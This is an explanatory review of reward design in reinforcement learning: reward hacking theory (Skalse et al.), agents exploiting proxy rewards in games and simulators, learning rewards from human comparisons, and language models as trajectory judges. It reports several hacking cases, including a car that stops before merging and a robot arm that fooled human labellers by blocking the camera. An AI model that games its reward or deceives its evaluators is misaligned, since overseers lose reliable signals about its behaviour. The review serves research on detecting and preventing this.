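*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers a much smaller part of the game: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass outside town and winning the first battle. In early experiments, PPO agents paced between two squares to collect movement rewards, or repeatedly pressed the A button, pressed the menu buttons or did nothing. One agent learned to save the game after coming downstairs.

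Their reward function can reward an agent for pacing back and forth. Its terms include 0.2 for each unit of distance moved and 20 for reaching tall grass. Before any penalties, 100 steps back and forth earn 20 from the distance term alone, as much as reaching the grass.

They added penalties to suppress this behaviour. The agent loses reward when it visits the same square more than three times in an episode, and loses more after five visits. It also loses reward for repeating a pattern within its last 20 actions, such as alternating between A and B, and for repeatedly returning to the same small area. Pressing the same button three times in a row brings a penalty of 0.1, with a further 0.2 beyond five presses, while using at least four different actions in a short stretch earns a tiny bonus. They also removed the Start and Select buttons. Harsher penalties had made training collapse because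 they outweighed the positive rewards.

In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. An episode counted as having a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times, and the new reward penalized both. Movement rose from 27.2% to 68.2% of all actions after the changes aimed at button-mashing. The penalties reduced the behaviour they targeted, but these figures do not show that the agent played better. The trained agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won the battle in about half, but Mudireddy and Patibandla do not report these rates for agents trained without the penalties.

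### When a reward is hackable

Patching loopholes one at a time raises the question of whether a designer could write a simplified reward that has none. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that question precise. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

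$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If one is the proxy and the other the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one choice of rooms above another that the owner prefers. It sometimes gives different scores to choices the owner values equally, or equal scores to choices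 the owner values differently, but the definition allows this.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues says that this is the general rule. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

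$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F^π(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times policy π does so. Each reward function has a direction of change in these visit counts that increases its return fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change increases one return and decreases the other, and an open region of policies contains one that makes this change. This holds even if the designer considers only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

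With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists, as it did for the robot that couldn't act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original proof, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also proves a counterpart to the main theorem for simulator errors. On large sets of policies, if a simulator ranks policies at all differently from the real environment, then under mild conditions it will rank some policy above a better one. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from 2018, in which an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom learned to move in a way that made the monsters' fireballs disappear, which doesn't work in the real game.

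The theorem means that a designer can't make a simplified reward safe by choosing its terms carefully. Unless the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, as it does with potential-based shaping, some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to protect against this by restricting the available policies or limiting how hard training optimizes the proxy. They also recommend validating a policy before deployment, however well it scores.

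A proxy can be hackable even if training never finds the harmful change, and a tiny loss counts as much as a disaster. The definition also treats both rewards alike, so a proxy is hackable if it merely undervalues some excellent policy that training would never discover. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". By this standard, OpenAI Five's 21-term reward was almost certainly hackable, yet the program beat the world champions. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and a policy that can vary freely in each of them. A neural network with far fewer parameters than the game has states can't do that, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

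Later work sets a weaker requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. Under its assumptions, the repaired reward is not hackable relative to that pair. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a proxy hacked when it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour but optimizing it produces a policy worse than the reference. This definition fits CoastRunners well, since hitting targets probably correlates with racing well among people who are trying to finish.

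### What happens as agents improve

To test how often training finds a loophole, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) used four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of COVID-19 policy, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulation of blood-sugar control. It compared each of nine proxy rewards with a true reward. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights. Others replaced what the designer cared about with a related quantity, or measured the right quantity in too small an area. The study also varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the policy network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations.

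More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. Optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine cases. In four, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed some threshold, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

Pan and colleagues' clearest example is a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short average commutes, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it joined the highway, because merging slows the many cars already there. Suppose nine cars drive at 30 metres per second, and merging would slow all ten to 25. If the tenth car stands still, the average speed is 27 instead of 25, but that car never completes its commute. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have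 seen nothing wrong with the proxy. Because of this risk, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting such policies by their unusual behaviour and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

*Correlated Proxies* used several of these environments to test a method that limits optimization by penalizing the new policy for visiting situations, and taking actions in them, at different rates from a trusted policy. The method improved the true reward in every environment tested. The usual penalty, which compares only action probabilities, was hard to tune in some environments because it either failed to prevent hacking or left little room for improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the proxy, so that the policy can't simply exploit the errors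 of just one.

Recent results on language models only partly match the pattern Pan and colleagues found. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold as models grew larger. In its test environment, hacking appeared only in models that also showed, when probed directly, some grasp of how to exploit the evaluator. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents writing software to a specification. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it did not reach zero for any model.

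The difference may come from what the agents know about the task. The highway policy received positions, speeds and a reward, and it couldn't tell from these that the waiting car was supposed to get home. A coding agent has a written specification, and a stronger model is better at working out what its author meant. Greater capability can therefore help an agent find a loophole or understand the intended task, but a policy that learns only from a written reward gets just the first benefit.

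## Learning a reward from human comparisons of trajectories

People can often recognize good play without being able to write a formula for it, and preference-based reinforcement learning makes use of this. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's play and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict rewards that agree with their choices, and the policy trains on the predicted rewards.

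Researchers had tried this on small problems for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their method runs three processes at the same time:

- The policy plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
- The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded play and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
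- The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. To learn more from each answer, the team trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although random pairs worked better on some tasks.

### From choices to rewards

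The reward model predicts a reward for each step, but a person chooses between whole clips. The method therefore adds up the predicted rewards in each clip to get the sums R₁ and R₂. A formula then has to turn these sums into the probability that the person picks clip 1.

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Sums of rewards can be negative, so the strength of a clip is the exponential of its sum:

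$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by e^{R₁} gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the sums. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in the same way.

To fit the reward model, training looks for the predictions that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimize, the cross-entropy loss:

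$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big( \mu_1 \log \hat P[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[2 \succ 1] \Big)$$

The sum runs over the comparisons. If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they picked clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is then 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if they pick clip 1 and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick clip 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to each sum is equal in size to the error in the predicted probability, which is 0.27 if they pick clip 1 and 0.73 if they pick clip 2.

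A single label entered by mistake could greatly increase this loss, for example by 10 when the sums are 10 and 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9P̂ + 0.05 and limits the loss from any one label to about 3.

### What the comparisons leave open

Many reward functions fit the same human choices. If two clips each have 25 steps, adding 1 to the reward for every step adds 25 to both totals and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore can't determine the offset of the rewards. The offset matters in a game that ends, because a bonus for every step encourages the agent to prolong the game. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also hid the ends of games from the agent, since an ending can reveal what the task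 is. To the agent, the game then never ends, so the offset doesn't affect which policy is best.

The scale of the rewards is also uncertain. In theory, it can be inferred from how often people make mistakes. If the rewards in two clips sum to 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the better clip 73% of the time, and doubling the sums to 4 and 2 raises this to 88%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons of clips of any length would determine the rewards for everything that can happen in the game, provided people make mistakes exactly as the formula assumes. If people never made mistakes, the labels would not determine the scale, because doubling all the rewards would fit their choices equally well or better. Christiano and colleagues treated the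 scale as arbitrary and rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread.

Comparisons of whole episodes also don't determine when in the episode the reward arrives. Potential-based shaping can change that timing without changing how episodes from the same starting state rank, so a reward and its shaped version fit the labels equally well.

For the same reason, the reward for a single step is only a guess. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the agent picks up a key at step 12 to one in which it only wanders. The loss pushes up the predicted reward equally for all 25 steps of the preferred clip. To learn that the key mattered, the model needs other comparisons in which people rejected clips with the same kind of wandering.

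Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that on a robot task a standard reward model gave almost the same reward to every step of a clip. Once the preferred clip has the higher total reward, the loss has little further effect. The researchers gave more weight to steps that resembled an expert's demonstration. With 100 labels and one demonstration, this raised the success rate at closing a box from 1.6% to 46.8%, but it made almost no difference on tasks where the standard method already did well. People can also give feedback on individual moments, as in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where they marked good and bad moments within an episode, such as the agent grabbing a red fruit when they had asked for yellow ones.

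The formula may also misdescribe how people choose, because it treats two clips with equal summed reward as equally good. In the key-and-door game, a clip of the agent carrying the key towards the door and a clip of it walking away both earn 0, but most people would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people instead judge regret, which is how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret fits human choices better, but summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to work with.

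Summed reward also remains the usual basis for training language models on human feedback. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes the further restriction that a single score per answer can't represent circular preferences. The same would hold for three strategies in a game that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors.

### Atari games from 5,500 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games with the score blacked out. Contractors played each game for five minutes, then compared 1.7-second clips. Most answers took three to five seconds, so 5,500 comparisons took roughly five hours. The clips covered about half a percent of the 50 million steps the policy played.

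The team also ran the method with synthetic labels, which a program computes by checking which clip scored more points. Comparing these runs with ordinary training on the score shows how much the method loses even when the labels contain no mistakes:

| Game | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to training on the score, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
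| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot, but never matched it |
| Enduro | Learned poorly, as did training on the score |

On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each game had only one run with human labels, so small differences could be due to chance. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

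In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking, which shaped the reward without anyone writing a bonus.

Comparisons can also teach an agent behaviour that the game does not score. With about 1,300 comparisons, the agent learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro for much of the time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

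When the team collected all the labels at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played the same volley over and over.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent can't learn from comparisons if none of its clips show behavior worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed this by starting with recordings of an expert player, three to nine episodes per game. The policy first learned to imitate the expert, then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In one version, the program also automatically labeled clips of the expert as better than early clips of the agent.

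In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone but learned to play both once it also had demonstrations. Across the nine games tested, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven.

The table compares the expert's average score with the scores of two agents that used the demonstrations. One agent was trained on a reward model fitted to synthetic and automatic labels, and the other was trained on the game's score.

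| Game | Expert | Reward model | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison favours the agent trained on the score, because it received the score at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of the other agent's play. Even so, the agent trained on labels did very poorly in Seaquest. The player controls a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface. The penalty for losing the game was smaller than the gain from staying down and shooting. The labels also did not show how much more the divers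 were worth, because comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100.

Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which hurt mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also tried to help, as they had in Enduro, but in these three games this made the results worse. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the score does not penalize, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

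### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Scores did not improve significantly in any game, although training should have been easier with a reward model that had already finished learning. Performance got much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

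The labels came from the game's score, so human error can't explain this. The reward models matched the score well over long stretches of play but less precisely over short ones, and a policy can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong time. For example, if the predicted reward rises just before the agent reaches a jewel, the agent may earn more reward by stepping back and forth in front of the jewel than by taking it.

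When the agent and the reward model learn together, such a trick soon shows up in the clips. People reject those clips, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although the score sometimes dropped temporarily in ordinary training too, especially when the labels contained mistakes. The method therefore worked partly because people stayed involved throughout training, and their involvement adds to its cost.

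### What limits human labels in complex games

The early experiments took little money or labelling time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels per hour, at which their full set of 6,800 would take about nine hours. But a newcomer can learn these games in minutes, and a clip of under two seconds is often enough to judge the play.

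A strategy in a long game may take many minutes to pay off, so people would have to watch much more. Watching two 45-minute games of Dota 2 takes an hour and a half and yields one label. At that rate, 5,500 comparisons would take 8,250 hours and cost about $124,000 at the $15 an hour that *BEDD* (2023) reports paying crowdworkers to evaluate Minecraft agents. Faster playback would help, but longer recordings also make it harder to work out which steps led to the preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* suggests that this difficulty explains the noise in its results with full trajectories.

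*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most preference research in robotics simulates the person to avoid the expense of collecting human comparisons. Tests with real people are often small. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers made 400 comparisons of a robot opening a window. That was too few for a standard method, but a reward model that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often.

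Labelling single frames gives more detail for the time spent than comparing trajectories. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) had a person answer three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car was hitting a barrier, about every frame of four and a half minutes of the racing game Trackmania. The work took less than an hour and produced 16,500 answers. But the designer has to know which questions matter, which brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward.

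Carefully judging long tasks takes people a lot of time, even outside games. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well reward models judge recordings of AI agents operating a computer. To establish the correct verdicts, three graduate students judged each recording independently, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. This work took roughly 800 hours in total.

Shen and colleagues argue that there are also few people who know a complex game well enough to judge it, and that even experts make mistakes when they weigh many constraints at once. For these reasons, the researchers gave the comparisons to a language model.

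Training labelers can make up for some of their lack of expertise. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning. On a driving task, five worked examples and a filter for inaccurate labels raised agreement with experts to 98%. They also collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games, all simple enough for a beginner to follow, and trained agents on fixed recordings of play. Human labels did at least as well as synthetic ones in all five games, but most of the differences were small. In Breakout, the agent scored 33.5 when trained with human labels, 3.0 with synthetic labels and 79.9 with the game's own score.

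Even a careful viewer can't judge what a clip doesn't show. A clip of a hero killing an enemy in Dota 2 looks like success, even if the other team is destroying the base at the same moment. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people comparing clips into seeing a grasp. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth. More labels from the original view would probably not have helped, because people would have kept making the same mistake.

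## Language models that compare whole episodes

Researchers first used language models to pass or fail episodes one at a time, and only later to compare them. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) described each outcome to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, asked whether the agent had behaved as the user wanted, and used the answer as the agent's reward.

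### A yes-or-no reward

Each prompt had up to four parts: a description of the game, the user's aim, an account of the episode, and a question about whether the episode met the aim. The user could state the aim in a phrase or show it through a few examples with the right answers. A rule converted "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used these numbers as rewards.

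Kwon and colleagues tried this on three kinds of game:

- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects, neither player gets anything. One aim was to reject any offer below 30% of the money.
- The matrix games were four two-player games, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player makes a single choice. The aims were textbook ideas such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff.
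- In Deal or No Deal, the agent and a partner have up to 100 turns to divide some books, hats and balls. The aims were negotiating styles, such as stubborn or competitive.

The baseline for the Ultimatum Game and Deal or No Deal was a small network trained on the same examples that GPT-3 received. In the matrix games GPT-3 received no examples, so the baseline was GPT-3 without the stated aim. The table gives accuracy averaged over the aims and three training runs.

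| Game | Labels, baseline | Labels, GPT-3 | Agent, baseline | Agent, GPT-3 | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Deal or No Deal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than the labels because an agent needed to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to avoid naming any wrong one. When the researchers shuffled which choices led to which payoffs, GPT-3's accuracy fell for most aims. They suspect that its training text included the usual versions of these games.

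GPT-3's main advantage was that it needed few examples. In the Ultimatum Game, the small network did about as well as GPT-3 when each had ten examples, but worse when each had one and GPT-3 also got a short explanation of that example. In Deal or No Deal, the small network would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

Label accuracy alone does not determine how well the agent learns. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, the labels in Deal or No Deal became about 15 percentage points less accurate, but the trained agents became 49 points less accurate. The kind of error matters too. For the "versatile" style (never repeating a proposal), the small network output "no" 96% of the time. About 70% of the negotiations weren't versatile, so its accuracy was similar to GPT-3's, but an agent that receives "no" almost every time has very little to learn from.

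These tests were easy in some respects. In the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, GPT-3 judged a fixed list of outcomes in advance, and the agents trained on the saved answers. Most of the aims also had exact definitions, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. For example, a competitive agent is one that gets more points than its partner, which a line of code can check. In a pilot study, ten people picked or invented a style, such as "polite", and supplied three examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 on average for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the reversed answers. The examples therefore had an effect, but agents trained to do the opposite are a weak comparison.

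A yes-or-no reward also has the weakness of any sparse reward. As long as the agent fails every episode, every answer is "no". Comparing episodes could help, because one failure can be better than another.

### From an episode to a reward in LLM4PG

LLM4PG, which Shen and colleagues tested on the Unlock game, replaces the person in preference-based learning with a language model. It has four steps.

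A program called the language interpreter first uses fixed rules to turn each recorded episode into a short description. For Unlock, the description covers whether the agent got the key and reached the door, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. The sample description in the prompt is of an agent that succeeded after taking 500 steps and dropping the key 67 times.

The language model then reads an outline of the game, the goal of succeeding in as few steps as possible, and the descriptions of two episodes. It has to answer 0 if the first episode is better, 1 if the second is, and 2 if they are equal. Shen and colleagues used Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen-max, two general-purpose models of the time.

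A small reward model, a network with two layers, learns from these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss that researchers use for human labels. It never sees the descriptions. Its inputs for Unlock are three numbers: whether the agent succeeded, the number of steps and the number of drops. Shen and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the predicted rewards r₁ and r₂:

$$\text{loss} = \text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \lambda\,(r_1^2 + r_2^2)$$

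Without the penalty, if the judge always preferred episode 1, training would push the two rewards apart without limit, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. With λ = 0.1, training on that one pair converges to rewards of about 0.8 and −0.8, and with λ = 0.01 to about 1.7 and −1.7. The penalty also fixes the rewards' offset, which comparisons alone don't determine, because adding 100 to both rewards would greatly increase the loss.

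Finally, PPO trains the agent on the learned reward alone. The agent still receives only one reward per episode, which the reward model produces at the end.

### Results on two small games

In Unlock, the agent trained on the learned reward converged after about 50,000 steps, while the agent trained on the game's own reward needed more than twice as many. The 50,000 figure appears to exclude the steps used to collect episodes for the language model to compare, because those episodes were collected before PPO training.

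Shen and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt asking for the agent to drop the key exactly three times before opening the door, with numbers closer to three being better. The game's own reward slightly discourages this, since the six extra steps cost about 0.011 if the limit is 500. The rival method was Lagrangian PPO, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The cost here was

$$c = (\text{number of drops} - 3)^2$$

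so an agent that never drops the key pays 9 times the weight, and one that drops it twice pays the weight once. Both methods produced agents that came close to three drops. LLM4PG did slightly better on both reward and cost, and Shen and colleagues could not find a weight that clearly reversed this. They measured reward with a learned predictor, though, and not with the game's own formula. The constraint is also a poor test of what language adds, since the designer can write it as a formula in one line, as the rival method did.

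In the other game, LavaGap, the agent has to find the single gap in a strip of lava, walk through it and reach an exit. An episode fails, with a reward of 0, if the agent touches lava or runs out of time. The reward model's inputs this time were success, the number of steps, whether the agent fell into lava and whether it got across. The agent learned slowly with the game's own reward and never fully mastered the task. It did better with the learned reward, while a hand-shaped reward could lead to worse results than the game's own.

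The hand-shaped reward was a weak opponent. It charged a failed episode a penalty equal to the number of steps taken. An agent that walks into the lava at step 10 therefore gets −10, while one that searches for the gap until a limit of 500 steps gets −500. A success is worth at most 1. Suppose the agent can either die at step 10 or search, with a probability p of succeeding and otherwise running out of time. Even if success pays the full 1, searching is better only when

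$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times 500 > -10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{490}{501} \approx 0.98$$

An agent that isn't almost certain to succeed would do best to die quickly. This is an inference from the formula, and Shen and colleagues do not give it as the reason for the poor result. It also depends on the discount factor, which they do not state. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for running out of time at step 500, discounted to the start of the episode, is −3.3, compared with −9.0 for dying at step 10, so searching is better. With the same γ and a limit of 200 steps, the penalty for running out of time is −26.8, and dying quickly is better again. Whatever the settings, a designer who wanted a fair comparison would have penalized falling into the lava more than surviving.

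Shen and colleagues do not report repeating the training runs with different random seeds, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. They also did not collect human labels for comparison or report how often the language model's verdicts were right.

### Reward design in the summary

LLM4PG is meant to reduce the need for expert knowledge in writing rewards, but a designer still had to choose what the interpreter reports and what the reward model receives. The game is about opening a door, so a designer would count dropped keys only if they already had them in mind. If the new request had been to avoid bumping into walls, the designer would have had to add a collision count to the description and a fourth input to the network, as well as a sentence to the prompt.

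The first input, success, also determines the game's own reward, so the method still needs a program that detects whether the door opened. The policy then can't exploit errors about success in the reward model, but the language model has little left to judge. For the basic Unlock task, a rule that prefers a successful episode to a failed one, and the shorter of two successful ones, would probably produce nearly the same labels. Training the same network on those labels would have shown how much the language model contributed. Its judgment matters more when the request includes three drops, because the labels then depend on whether three drops in 200 steps are better than two drops in 60.

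The choice of inputs also removes much of the benefit of comparing failures. Every failed episode of Unlock lasts until time runs out, so two failures have the same values for success and number of steps, and the reward model can distinguish them only by the number of drops. The language model may well prefer an agent that found the key to one that never did, but the reward model has no input for finding the key, so it can reflect that preference only when the agent also dropped the key. Rewarding partial progress therefore probably doesn't explain the faster learning. A possible explanation is that the learned reward separates a late success from a failure more clearly than the original formula, which gives only 0.1 for opening the door at the last moment.

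In LavaGap, the network does have an input for partial progress, namely whether the agent crossed the lava. That may be why the learned reward helped more there. But a designer who knows that crossing matters could have written a bonus for it, and Shen and colleagues did not test one.

Larger games need longer summaries, which require more decisions about what to include. *MisoDICE* (2025) has GPT-4o compare recorded battles from StarCraft II. The prompts give the remaining health and shields on both sides, the number of deaths, the positions and types of units, and the time until their weapons can fire again. The choice of what to report can affect whether a loophole appears. For example, reporting total damage would make the shield-regrowing trick from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge look like excellent play, but reporting the number of surviving enemies would not.

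A better judge doesn't help if the summary it reads omits the relevant fact. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed this with a simulated customer support desk by inserting single faults into correct runs, including four types that leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, but it flagged the original, correct runs at the same rate because its input was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

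Similarly, in Unlock, one agent may spin on the spot and another may search the room methodically without finding the key. If both run out of time without dropping anything, the interpreter describes them identically.

### Comparing the raw record

Another approach is to show the language model every step instead of a summary. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) tested this in a game on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent earns a point for each step it spends on a goal square. The prompt explained the scoring, named the goal square and listed the positions in two trajectories of 100 steps each. Four Qwen2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did poorly, mainly because they miscounted the visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 was right on all 100 pairs tested. In a sample answer, ChatGPT wrote a few lines of Python to count the visits and found 68 in one trajectory and 71 in the other.

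A model that can run code solves the counting problem, but in this game the designer could have run the same code without the model. Cases where nobody has said what to count are harder.

Language models can be unreliable at comparing two poor attempts. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2025), Tu, Sun and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on tasks such as pressing a button, using GPT-4o-mini to compare pairs of ten-step segments written out as coordinates. Early in training, both segments usually show failure. In one pair, the arm drifts upwards in one segment and to the back left in the other, and even a person would find it hard to tell which is better. Tu and colleagues call this query ambiguity. On the button task, the model's labels agreed with the task's own reward only 58.2% of the time, compared with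 about 50% for guessing, and the policy remained poor.

They then asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This check removed 34% to 38% of the pairs on the four tasks they analyzed. Agreement rose to 64.8%, and to 72.3% when they also trained the reward model on better trajectories that GPT-4o-mini had written itself. They attribute this second increase to the improved policy giving the judge more varied play to compare.

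Even in the best case, more than a quarter of the labels disagreed with the task's own reward, compared with 5% to 10% for the people who labelled Atari clips. In tests on eight tasks with five training runs each, the full method still did about as well overall as PEBBLE, a standard preference-based method that took its labels directly from the task's reward. The full method learned more slowly on some tasks.

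A reward model can tolerate this much error if the errors are random. Suppose the judge picks the better segment with probability q, whichever pair it reads. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the gap between the two predicted rewards is

$$R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}} = \log\frac{q}{1 - q}$$

For q = 0.582 the gap is 0.33, and for q = 0.723 it is 0.96. The gap shrinks as the labels get worse but stays positive as long as q is above one half, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the segments correctly. But if the errors always favour the same kind of play, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

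### Order effects

Some language models tend to favor whichever item comes first or second, a systematic error that designers can detect by showing each pair in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this with pairs of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second-placed summary both times in 794 pairs and the first-placed one both times in one pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second-placed summary both times in 68 pairs and the first-placed one both times in 38. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that the effect on longer texts varied greatly between models and between datasets.

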